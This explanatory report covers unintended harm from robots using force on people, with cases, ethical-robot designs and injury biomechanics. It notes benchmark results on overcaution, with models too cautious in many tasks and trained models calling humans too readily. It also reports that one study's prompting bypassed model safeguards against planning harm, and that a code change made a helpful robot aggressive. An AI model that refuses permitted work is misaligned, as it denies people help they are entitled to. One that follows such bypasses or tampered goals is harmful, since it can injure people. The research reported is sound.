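# Unintended consequences of forceful physical action by autonomous robots

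## What counts as forceful action by a robot, and where does it happen?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions. Many such robots are heavy, fast or strong enough to hurt people. Designers usually try to keep them from using force on people, but a robot could also do so deliberately to protect someone from a worse harm, and that force can itself cause an injury.

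*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a very simple case. A robot and a human are both heading for a hole deep enough to seriously endanger either of them. The robot can detect the hole and track the human, and it can stand still, go straight, bear left or bear right. The human will fall in unless the robot bears right, in which case it may collide with her before she reaches the edge. Winfield, Blum and Liu rated a slow collision as much less dangerous than the fall, so their robot chose the collision. In a laboratory test, a second small wheeled robot stood in for the human and a virtual square on the floor for the hole. The first robot cut across the second one's path, and the near-collision turned the second robot away.

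This scene illustrates most of the subject's terms. The robot's turn to the right is a forceful action, which means any movement by a robot that pushes, strikes, holds, blocks or shoots at a person, or that moves a heavy body with a person in its path. It is also an intervention, because the robot takes it to prevent a harm that it predicts. If the collision works but the woman breaks her wrist as she falls, the broken wrist is a side effect, an unintended result of the action. If she mistakes the robot's approach for an attack and kicks it, and her companion picks up a stick, that is escalation, a rise in force or hostility that follows from someone's response to an action. If a steel plate covers the hole and the robot's sensors miss the plate, the robot has knocked her over on a false alarm, which means it detected a threat that was not there.

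A decision procedure is the rule or computation by which an agent chooses what to do, given what it knows. The outcome is what happens afterwards, whatever the agent expected. To judge whether a robot did harm, we also need something to compare the outcome with. One common standard is the inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had the robot done nothing. A broken wrist is better than this baseline if the hole was open and the person would have had a bad fall, but worse if the steel plate was in place and the person would have walked across unharmed.

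### Three kinds of force

A robot can hurt a person through accidental contact during a task that has nothing to do with that person. For example, a robot arm swinging round to pick up a box can hit a worker who has leaned in.

A different kind of force comes from the movement of the machine's own mass. A driverless car that pulls over to the kerb moves a tonne or more of metal sideways, through space a cyclist may be using. The movement is deliberate and may be a safety measure, but any contact with a person is unintended.

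Another kind of force is aimed at a person and achieves its purpose through contact or obstruction. Examples include the collision at the hole, a grip on an arm, a jet of pepper spray and a bullet. A rough test for aimed force is whether the movement would be pointless if nobody were there. The robot arm would still pick up the box and the car would still reach the kerb, but the robot at the hole would have had no reason to turn right.

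The Policing Project, a policy centre at New York University's law school, makes a similar distinction in its proposed rules for police robots. The rules treat force against a person and physical threats separately from other deliberate contact, such as blocking someone's way. They would allow this other contact without consent only in search and rescue or to keep people from a hazard. The hole seems to be a clear example of such a hazard. But the rules also forbid any use of a robot that is reasonably likely to injure a person, so a collision hard enough to stop a walking adult might satisfy one clause and violate another.

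### Who chooses the movement

A person chooses a teleoperated robot's actions from a distance. With a supervised robot, software selects the actions while a person watches and can approve or stop them. An autonomous robot acts without a person checking each movement. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, a review of research on robots that might use force to protect victims of attack, proposes a finer scale, borrowed from the car industry's standard for driving automation. That standard runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere.

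These labels fit individual functions better than whole machines. In *Robots and ethics*, Nathan reports the roboticist Darwin Caldwell's view that a Eurofighter Typhoon should count as a robot because it cannot fly safely without constant computer intervention. A pilot still decides where it goes and whether it fires. Likewise, software can keep a small drone level while a person steers it into somebody. For forceful action, the function that matters is the choice to make contact, so it is useful to ask who or what makes that choice. It also matters how much time there is to make it, because someone with half a second to object can hardly supervise the machine.

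By this measure, the best-known police cases involve no autonomy at all.

### Dallas in 2016, and what followed

In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and wounded nine more along with two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). He then held out on the second floor of a community college while police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. When the talks failed, officers placed an explosive charge of about one pound on the extended arm of a bomb-disposal robot, sent the robot in and detonated the charge, killing him. In 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), the police chief, David Brown, says every other option would have put officers in grave danger. The three specialists the station consulted knew of no earlier case in which a police robot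 had killed a suspect.

Police had used robots in standoffs before, with less force. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* mentions two cases. In Ohio in 2014, officers ended a nine-hour standoff by using a robot to spray a robbery suspect with tear gas. In San Jose in 2015, a bomb-disposal robot brought a phone and a pizza to a man who was threatening suicide.

The Dallas robot was radio-controlled and had no autonomous features. Nathan compares it to a lump of explosive on the end of a long fishing rod, and is baffled that anyone would object to the robot itself, separately from the decision to kill. Opponents of armed police robots respond, as the Policing Project explains, that an officer may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in the room. Neither side offers measurements, and the Policing Project asks for research before any police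 force arms a robot. The Dallas case can show how people behave when a machine lets them use force from safety, but it isn't evidence of how well a robot would make its own choices.

No US police force has killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, according to an undated text by the Policing Project, but forces in Haiti have killed far more people this way. In 2025 Haiti's government set up a task force to fight the criminal gangs that control much of the capital. The task force includes police units and works alongside private contractors, but Taipei Times (2026) describes it as operating outside the oversight of the national police. It flies quadcopters, small four-rotor drones, that carry explosives. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly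 belonged to no criminal group. Human Rights Watch judges that many of the strikes look like deliberate and unlawful killings, so not all of this harm was unintended. The organization knows of no other place where law enforcement has used explosive quadcopters repeatedly.

Human operators choose every one of these strikes, watching detailed live video from the drones and controlling both the flight and the weapon. Their control did not prevent the attack of 20 September 2025, when a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was about to hand out birthday gifts to local children. Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people outside the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12.

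The drones have also killed the people handling them. Two Haitian police officers died when an explosive drone went off by accident at their base, according to a photograph caption published with a Reuters report (2026). Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), an Italian report from Port-au-Prince, says three soldiers from a Salvadoran contingent also died while handling their own drone. Il Post found that the campaign was still running in December 2026, but had slowed because the gangs had left some of the central districts. A cleric there, sceptical of the recent operations, conceded that the drones had helped police take a strategic post near an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in two months. An estimate of the harm that would occur in Haiti without the drones would have to include gang killings like these.

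### Where robots can use force on people now

Humanoid robots, machines with a roughly human body, are the fastest-growing group with published figures. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and more than 16,000 in the third quarter (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). A rival firm counted about 19,100 in the first half, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Manufacturers disagree over whether a machine with a human torso on wheels counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which makes walking robots, says it does not.

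Where the robots work matters more for the risk of injury. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, which puts 33.6 per cent in entertainment and shows and 19 per cent in guiding visitors around public places. So about half are in jobs that bring them close to people who have had no training with robots. Another 27 per cent are in research and the production of training data, 12.8 per cent in manufacturing and 4.9 per cent in logistics. Counterpoint does not list homes separately, and all uses outside these categories total less than 3 per cent. One Chinese theme-park operator expects to have about 1,000 humanoids from the manufacturer Agibot by the end of 2026, IT之家 reports, while factory and warehouse work remains mostly at the trial stage.

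In these settings staff choose the show, the route or the job, and software generally handles balance and limb movement. A humanoid at a fair can fall on a child or hit a visitor with an arm, even though it has no reason to apply force to anyone. Such force counts as accidental contact or moving mass. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology as humanoids move from industrial sites into everyday life.

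Robotaxis, taxis without a human driver, give software the most control. The passenger picks a destination and the operating company decides which streets the cars may use. Software controls when the car brakes, swerves or pulls over, often acting faster than any person could intervene, and each of these actions changes how a heavy vehicle moves among people. Security robots that patrol shopping centres and car parks are slower and lighter. They typically steer themselves but leave any confrontation to human guards, so the force they exert comes from their own weight.

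Schools are starting to install drones that can use force against people, though so far human pilots fly them. Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, offers small drones that are kept in wall-mounted boxes and flown at an attacker. ABC7's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine American schools were being equipped with them. The company planned 39 drones for one of these schools, Deltona High School in Florida, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026); the state provided $557,000 for trial programmes in three school districts. Each drone weighs about a kilogram and can flash lights, sound a siren, spray pepper gel or ram a person at 60 to 70 miles an hour. Pepper gel counts as a less-lethal weapon. Such weapons, which include stun guns and pepper spray, are meant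 to stop a person without killing but can still kill.

A member of staff who sees a gun presses a panic button. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one person in Austin then tracks the suspect, another selects views from the school's cameras, and a tactical commander, usually someone with hostage rescue experience, sits with the drone pilots. The company wants to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60. In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the company's director of tactical operations says the pilots would talk over the drone's radio to a child who is walking down a corridor with a gun, but would go straight to ramming or pepper gel if the person is shooting. The company says that no artificial intelligence operates the drones.

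No one has yet used the system against a real attacker, so the evidence for it comes from demonstrations. In one, described in *Photos* (Hartman, 2026), drones flew at up to 50 miles an hour through a Texas school during the winter break and could knock a punching dummy to the ground. Police officers, other first responders and actors were in the building instead of students. Unlike a real attacker, a dummy can't take cover behind a student, and the people in the building knew it was a drill. Kenneth Trump, who runs a school-security consultancy, told Straight Arrow that he saw "a high risk of unintended consequences".

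Armies use the largest numbers of armed machines. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides fly thousands of explosive drones a month, of the same general type as those in Haiti. According to Il Post, the pilot wears closed goggles and sees the view from the drone until it explodes. A drone in Ukraine usually kills one person, while the Haitian average is 8.8 deaths per operation, though an operation may involve more than one drone. Il Post attributes the difference to the surroundings, which are deserted ground in Ukraine and crowded neighbourhoods in Haiti. Similar machines under similar control can therefore have very different outcomes depending on who is nearby. On other armed robots, software may do the driving while a soldier decides whether to fire. A weapon whose software also picks the target would combine autonomy with aimed force.

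Autonomous decision-making and deliberate force against people still mostly occur separately. Software has the most freedom to act in cars and, to a degree, in humanoids, where force on people is a by-product of doing something else. When force is aimed at someone, as in Dallas, Haiti and Deltona, people make the decision to use it. There are therefore few recorded cases of robots deciding for themselves to use force on a person, and much of the evidence about such robots has to come from laboratory work, accidents with other machines and studies of humans who use force. This report uses that evidence to explain how force produces results that nobody intended and why good reasoning by the robot does not prevent them.

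## How does a robot decide to use force to prevent harm?

The robot at the hole turned right because its software had simulated every action it could take and compared the results. Winfield and colleagues call this software a consequence engine. It dates from 2014 and ran on very simple robots, but a reader can follow each of its steps on paper, unlike those of the models that plan for robots today.

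### The consequence engine

An ordinary controller drives the robot towards a goal and steers it away from obstacles. The consequence engine runs alongside this controller and can change its choice of action. Every half second, the engine takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the human, then simulates each of the robot's possible actions, assuming the human keeps moving in a straight line. Another part of the program gives each simulated result two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A short rule then picks an action.

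For the hole, the scores look like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If all the robot's actions leave the human equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the human. Turning right gives her a score of 4 and the other three actions give her a score of 10, so the robot turns right and collides with her.

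The robot's own score plays no part in that choice. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, gives a slightly different rule, in which the robot chooses the action with the lowest combined score. At the hole, both rules lead to the collision, which has a combined score of 8 (4 + 4), compared with 10 for the next-best actions. The rules would lead to different actions if the collision were certain to destroy the robot. Turning right would then have a combined score of 14, so a robot using the combined score would stand still and let her fall.

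The 2014 rule also sets no minimum benefit. If standing still left the human at 5 and a collision left her at 4, the robot would still collide with her. The table doesn't include probabilities either, so a predicted fall scores 10 however uncertain the prediction is. If we assume that the scores can be averaged and that the collision is certain, a fall with a 40 per cent chance of happening has an average score of 4, the same as the collision. At any lower chance, the robot would do better to leave her alone.

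The laboratory version compared more than four actions. Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck, and a simulator that ran roughly 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulated movement. They chose to look 10 seconds ahead, long enough for the robot standing in for the human to travel 70 centimetres, and so had time to simulate about 30 actions. Each action was a point for the robot to drive to, on a grid covering a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal.

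A formula replaced the hand-written scores. It favoured points near the robot's goal, and a stronger term favoured points closer to another robot only when the simulation showed that robot in danger. Winfield and colleagues added no penalty for getting close to another robot, because infrared sensors already kept the machines from colliding. The physical robots therefore never had to weigh the harm of a collision against the harm of a fall, the central comparison in the four-action example.

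### Three trials and a dithering robot

Winfield and colleagues first tested the rescuing robot alone. They placed its goal so that the direct route ran through the virtual hole, and the robot steered round the hole every time. They then added the stand-in for the human, which could not detect the hole. The rescuing robot intercepted the stand-in in every run, then continued towards its own goal.

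Winfield recalls in a blog post from the time that they felt a paper needed more than a working machine, so they added a second stand-in. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (about 42 per cent of runs).

Even in the runs where both stand-ins fell, the robot had enough time to save one. Winfield's explanation is that it dithered. The simulation predicted that one stand-in would fall, and the robot set off towards it. Half a second later the engine ran again, with no record of its previous choice, and by then the other stand-in was in danger too. If the new scores favoured the other stand-in, the robot turned round. A few such turns used up the time it needed to reach either. A robot that kept to its first choice for a few seconds could have saved one.

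The fault is harder to remove because it was also useful for the engine to replace its old prediction with a new one every half second. The simulation assumed that a stand-in would travel in a straight line, but real e-pucks don't. With frequent updates, these errors shrank as the rescuer got closer. Without them, the rescuer might have driven to a place where the stand-in no longer was.

Random noise helped the robot. The e-pucks never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one stand-in before the other, which gave the robot a head start towards that one. In three runs, it turned that stand-in away early enough to save the other as well. The 58 per cent success rate was therefore due in large part to small inaccuracies in the equipment, and the robot might have done worse in a more precise laboratory.

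Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins because they thought whom to save was a question for ethics, not engineering.

### What the trials left out

The rescuing robot only had to detect obstacles at close range. A motion-tracking system in the laboratory measured the robots' positions, and the hole's location was programmed in beforehand, so the rescuer could not have responded if someone had moved the hole or put a plank across it. The simulations ran on a laptop rather than on the robot.

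The stand-ins also made the rescue easy because their own obstacle avoidance turned them away as soon as the rescuer came near. A person might instead stop, step round the robot or shove it. Winfield acknowledged in 2025 that the score of 4 for a collision actually stood for obstacle avoidance, with no collision. The trials are good evidence that a robot can simulate and compare its options fast enough to intercept something slow, but they did not test what happens when a robot hits a person.

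A follow-up used two small humanoid robots of a type called Nao, one of them again standing in for a human. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, gave the other an "Ethical Layer" that ran about once a second. It guessed the human's destination from the direction in which her head pointed, assumed that she would walk straight there and tested up to five places where the robot could go. For each one it predicted how far from a dangerous spot the human would end up, and turned that distance, d, in metres, into a score:

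q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here a higher score is better. A human who ends up on the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, one who stops a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and one who stops half a metre away scores about 0.92. The Ethical Layer overrode the robot's existing plan only if the scores of its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. This threshold, which the 2014 rule lacked, stops the robot from intervening for a trivial gain.

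The Nao robot blocked the way to the dangerous spot for the human, who was played by a second robot. When the human had ordered it to go somewhere else, it blocked the way first and then carried out the order. Both robots halted automatically if they came within half a metre of each other, so these experiments involved no contact either. The Nao robot was also faster, with a top speed of 8 centimetres a second compared with the human's 3. A robot trying to catch a running adult may not have this advantage.

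By 2025 Winfield had come to think that people probably shouldn't build robots like these. He knew of none in use outside research and expected none for some years. He had explained his doubts earlier in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, a post about a 2018 paper with Vanderelst in which a small change to the code turned a helpful robot aggressive. He argues there that even strong oversight may not stop unscrupulous people from tampering with a robot's ethics. He considers the risk serious enough to question whether driverless cars and other safety-critical machines should make ethical decisions at all. A more accurate consequence engine would not remove this risk, because anyone who tampered with the robot could use the improved engine too.

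### A governor that can veto force

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2009. Their "ethical governor", developed with US Army funding, sits between an armed drone's controller and its weapons. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor can block or modify it.

The governor first compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It then checks for an order that requires the drone to fire, and blocks the attack if there isn't one. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It still blocks the attack if that harm would be too great for the importance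 of the target.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack under a rule protecting cultural sites, including cemeteries. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor therefore estimates consequences, but only after the fixed rules have allowed an attack. It also relies on the drone to identify the target correctly, which Arkin and his colleagues assumed would eventually be possible.

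The two designs treat inaction differently. The consequence engine scores standing still like any other action, and a bad score can lead the robot to use force. With the governor, the robot holds fire unless the proposed attack passes every check. If the robot at the hole had a governor with a rule against hitting people, the governor would block the right turn and the woman would fall in. Because the governor can't start a rescue, the risk is mainly that it fails to prevent harm, while the consequence engine can cause an injury that would not otherwise have happened.

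### Language and vision models

Many newer robots get their plans from vision-language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and images and can respond to a picture and an instruction together. Any ability these robots have to judge danger comes from their training and their instructions, not from a table of danger scores that someone wrote for them.

A vision-language model can choose how much force a robot applies. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling*, Xie, Conway and colleagues (2025) connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a robot arm and a humanoid. They drew arrows on the camera image to show the model which way was up, forward and sideways. The model worked out which direction the object had to move, estimated its weight and friction, and specified the strength and duration of a push or twist. A separate controller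 then applied that force.

The tasks were pushing a bottle, pushing a chair, and opening and closing the lid of a tool case. With the best arrangement of cameras and arrows, the robot arm succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts. The model chose a suitable movement 80 per cent of the time and a suitable force about 66 per cent of the time, and an error in either could make a task fail. An attempt to push someone away from danger could fail in the same ways. When the humanoid pushed a chair with a person sitting in it, the model accounted for the extra weight but judged direction less accurately because the robot's camera was tilted.

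The model could also learn from a failed attempt. When the bottle was heavier than it looked, feedback from the robot raised the success rate from 25 per cent to 70 per cent after one correction and to 100 per cent after three. However, a robot trying to stop someone from falling into a hole is unlikely to get a second attempt.

Gemini took about 12 seconds to answer, and the two other models that Xie and colleagues timed took 24 and 31 seconds. The consequence engine predicted only 10 seconds ahead, so the woman could have fallen in before any of these models answered. Newer models may be faster. A robot can also use simpler software for fast reactions, but that software then has to decide when to use force.

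Xie and colleagues also found that their prompting method could bypass the safeguards that normally stop models from planning harm. Limits on a robot's force and speed might help, but they point out that catching a falling person, carrying someone to safety or defending a bystander from an attacker can require a lot of force. A limit low enough to prevent every injury could also prevent these rescues.

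A robot must also choose when to act. If it acts too late, the person is already hurt, and if it acts too early, it may grab someone who was about to stop anyway. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this timing with 287 short videos, generated with AI from real reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. They asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. Half a second is a demanding standard, since the researchers kept videos on which the human judges' own answers had a standard deviation of up to a second. But the models could look back over a finished clip, while a robot has to act before it knows how the scene will end.

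In the same tests, models were better at recognizing a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a written description about 92 per cent of the time. When Jindal and colleagues described an action and asked how it would affect the risk, the best score was 74 per cent. The consequence engine was meant to make this kind of prediction. Models also did worse with video than with text, and the smaller, faster ones, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse than the large ones.

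More recent models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on image sequences. A model had to choose whether the robot should go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also choose to recover from a mistake or call a human. To get full marks, it had to choose correctly, identify any danger and propose a workable next step. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got full marks on 56.1 per cent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of the sequences.

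Only a minority of the leading models' errors were reckless. Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot to go ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, precautions or human help. But it was too cautious in 49 per cent of the single-image tasks where going ahead was right. Models could also recognize a danger and still plan badly for it. In sequences that called for precautions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate response in 27.1 per cent of the cases where it had understood the danger and chosen the right kind of response.

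These tests cover only decisions, and no robot moves. Each test starts from a task that someone has given the robot, such as handing over a knife. None of the six responses is specifically to push or grab a person who is in danger from something else. The closest is to call a human, and training can make models do that too readily. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples. Afterwards, more of both models' decisions were fully correct, but both also called for human help more often when the robot could have fixed the problem itself. Waiting for help does little harm when a robot has dropped a cup, but someone walking towards a hole may fall in before help arrives.

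## What injuries can follow when the force is applied as planned?

Even if the robot at the hole chooses in time, reads the scene correctly and moves exactly as planned, it can still hurt the woman. The consequence engine rated the collision 4 out of 10, but that score does not correspond to any particular speed or force. Engineers who build factory robots have had to work out actual figures for both, because some of their machines share a workspace with people all day.

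### Impact and clamping

When a robot runs into someone, a brief impact is usually followed by slower, sustained pressure (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots working next to people, counts a contact of less than half a second as a brief impact. It allows at least twice as much force in an impact as in sustained contact, because human tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

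Clamping is sustained contact that the person can't back away from, and a robot that restrains somebody does it deliberately. If a robot pushes someone against a wall, its motors can keep pressing after the robot has stopped moving. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts early deaths of workers crushed by industrial robots, including one in the United States in 1984, when a robot pinned a man against a steel safety pole. His heart stopped, and he died five days later.

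### How fast a robot may touch someone

The specification derives a speed from the force that a part of the body can bear. It models a collision as two masses, the robot and the body part that is hit, with a spring between them representing the soft tissue.

The robot arrives at speed *v* and the spring starts to compress. The robot slows down and the person speeds up until both are moving at the same speed, which is when the spring is at its shortest and the force is greatest. By then, the spring has absorbed energy equal to ½ × reduced mass × *v*². The reduced mass combines the two masses:

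1 / reduced mass = 1 / person's mass + 1 / robot's mass

A spring under a force *F* stores energy equal to *F*² / (2 × stiffness). If we set the two energies equal and put in the highest force allowed, we get the highest speed allowed:

permitted speed = force limit / √(reduced mass × body stiffness)

For an adult's chest, the specification limits force to 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 for a brief impact. It sets the stiffness at 25,000 newtons per metre and the mass at 40 kg, which is less than a whole adult because only part of the body takes the blow. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, kept the specification's contact limits unchanged.

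The G1, a small humanoid made by Unitree, weighs about 35 kg, according to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026). If the whole robot walks into a person's chest, the reduced mass is 18.7 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(18.7 × 25,000), or about 0.41 metres a second. That is less than a third of the usual adult walking speed of about 1.4 metres a second. At walking speed, the model predicts a peak force of about 960 newtons, more than three times the limit.

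The same sum for other masses gives these speeds for a brief impact on the chest:

| What hits the chest | Mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 1 kg | 1.8 m/s |
| Robot limb, if only 3 kg of it takes part in the blow | 3 kg | 1.1 m/s |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg | 0.41 m/s |
| Large humanoid | 80 kg | 0.34 m/s |

Extra weight lowers the allowed speed less and less as the robot gets heavier. Even an enormously heavy robot would be allowed to move at 0.28 metres a second, provided that the person was free to move back. The small drones that some American schools are installing can ram an attacker at roughly 15 times the speed in the table. They are meant to hurt, but a pupil hit by mistake would be hit just as hard.

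The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person, so a robot can exceed the limit while standing still. If the woman walks towards the hole at 1.4 metres a second and the robot steps in front of her and stops, the collision exceeds the limit more than three times over. The robot would have to give way as she reached it and slow her down gradually. Stopping a 70 kg adult over half a second takes an average force of about 200 newtons, which is below the limit for a brief impact but above the limit for sustained contact. A gentle catch is therefore just possible in theory, if the robot can keep the force almost constant and spread it over a wide area. A hard edge or a finger would concentrate the force and could exceed the specification's limit on pressure.

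### Children and frail people

A collision above the limit doesn't necessarily cause an injury, because the limits are based on pain, which normally starts well before tissue is damaged. A healthy adult hit in the chest at 0.41 metres a second would probably get a bruise at worst. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find out when it began to hurt. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers who ran the project with the university, explains that the pressure was applied slowly with a small plunger.

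The Mainz study included no children and nobody in poor health, so it can't supply the force and stiffness values needed to set a sensible limit for a child. Changing only the body mass in the formula makes the problem worse. If the mass behind the chest is 12 kg instead of 40, the permitted speed rises from 0.41 to 0.59 metres a second, because a lighter body is easier to push away. An old person with brittle bones might break a rib at a force that only begins to hurt a healthy adult.

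A person's height also affects where a robot might hit them. A hand that would touch an adult on the chest or stomach may be level with a child's face. The specification gives no allowance for brief impacts to the face or skull, so the formula gives no permitted speed for them.

The standard was also written for factories. Part 2, which contains the limits, does not apply to law enforcement or military uses, according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists further exclusions from Part 1, including service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home. An engineer can still use these limits for a robot in a shopping centre, but nobody has shown that they protect shoppers.

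### Falls, holds and stun guns

The contact model ends when the spring is fully compressed, but the worst injury may come a second later. If a push knocks the woman over and she does nothing to break her fall, her head drops about 1.6 metres and hits the floor at about 5.6 metres a second. That is almost 14 times the speed at which the robot was allowed to touch her chest, and the floor is much harder than a padded robot. A push that causes no pain can therefore kill, depending on her balance, the surface she lands on and whether she saw the robot coming. If she puts her hands out, she may break a wrist instead, and an older person may break a hip.

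A stun gun's current makes the muscles contract, so the person may fall stiffly with their arms at their sides, unable to break the fall. The best figures come from human police. Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009), in *Safety and Injury Profile of Conducted Electrical Weapons Used by Law Enforcement Officers Against Criminal Suspects*, followed 1,201 people after American officers used such weapons on them. Three of them (0.25 per cent) were significantly injured, two with bleeding or other damage inside the skull after a fall. Two more people died in custody, but medical examiners did not attribute either death to the weapon.

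Restraint can kill by restricting a person's breathing. The ribs must expand and the diaphragm must move down to draw in air, and weight on the chest or back hinders both. Someone who has been fighting or running also needs more oxygen than usual. The 140-newton limit for sustained contact with the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kg, is the point where pressure begins to hurt, so it doesn't show that a person can breathe under that load for ten minutes. A 35 kg robot lying on someone would press down with about 340 newtons.

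There is no good data on how often robots would cause such deaths, but there is some for human police. *Injuries Associated with Police Use of Force* (Bozeman, Stopyra and colleagues, 2018) covers 914 suspects on whom officers from three American police departments used force. Sixteen, or 1.8 per cent, had a moderate or severe injury, and one died, from gunshots. A study of this size can easily miss a kind of death that happens once in several thousand cases. The Associated Press investigation *Lethal Restraint* (2024) searched for those deaths directly and found 1,036 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after American police subdued them with force that is not supposed to kill, such as holds, blows and stun guns.

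The American research project Mapping Police Violence estimated in 2024 that US police use force on at least 300,000 people a year and injure about 100,000 of them. The Associated Press counted roughly 100 deaths a year, which suggests about one death for every 3,000 people on whom police use force. This figure is rough because the two sources cover different years and count force differently, and the Associated Press probably missed some deaths. But medical officials held that the police had caused or contributed to only about half of the deaths it found. Many of the dead had drugs in their blood or a diseased heart, which makes it hard to tell what effect the hold itself had.

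A robot's rate could be higher or lower than this. An officer can feel a person go limp, hear them say that they can't breathe and roll them onto their side. A robot would need sensors and software to do each of these things. A robot doesn't get tired or angry, though, and it could release its grip after a fixed time. Neither advantage helps with the fall, because a robot may be unable to catch a person it has pushed off balance.

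### Why switching off a walking robot is dangerous

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it topple onto whoever is next to it, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. A button that cuts the power is the usual remedy for a dangerous machine. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, brakes then lock the joints and the arm stays where it is.

Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person's body, but a small part is enough to exceed the chest limit in the worked example, which corresponds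 to about 1.6 joules stored in the tissue.

This leaves a human supervisor with a bad choice when a robot is holding someone too tightly, because the stop button may end the grip but drop the robot on top of them. Leaving the power on can also be dangerous. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 tripped and fell, then began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it. If it was still on the ground, cutting its power would have stopped the kicks without risking another fall.

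Manufacturers are trying several ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling on someone. The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told the Wall Street Journal that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate, a Californian firm, puts its robot on wheels, with the heavy battery in the base. Agility Robotics has a new humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

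Kneeling makes sense in a warehouse, where the robot's work can wait. But a robot that kneels whenever somebody comes near can't pull anyone away from a hole, and one that sinks to the ground while holding a person may take the person down with it. ISO expects to publish a standard by mid-2028 on robots that can lose their balance. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, a Hebrew summary of the Wall Street Journal report, gives its number as ISO 25785-1.

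### Injuries from humanoids in 2025 and 2026

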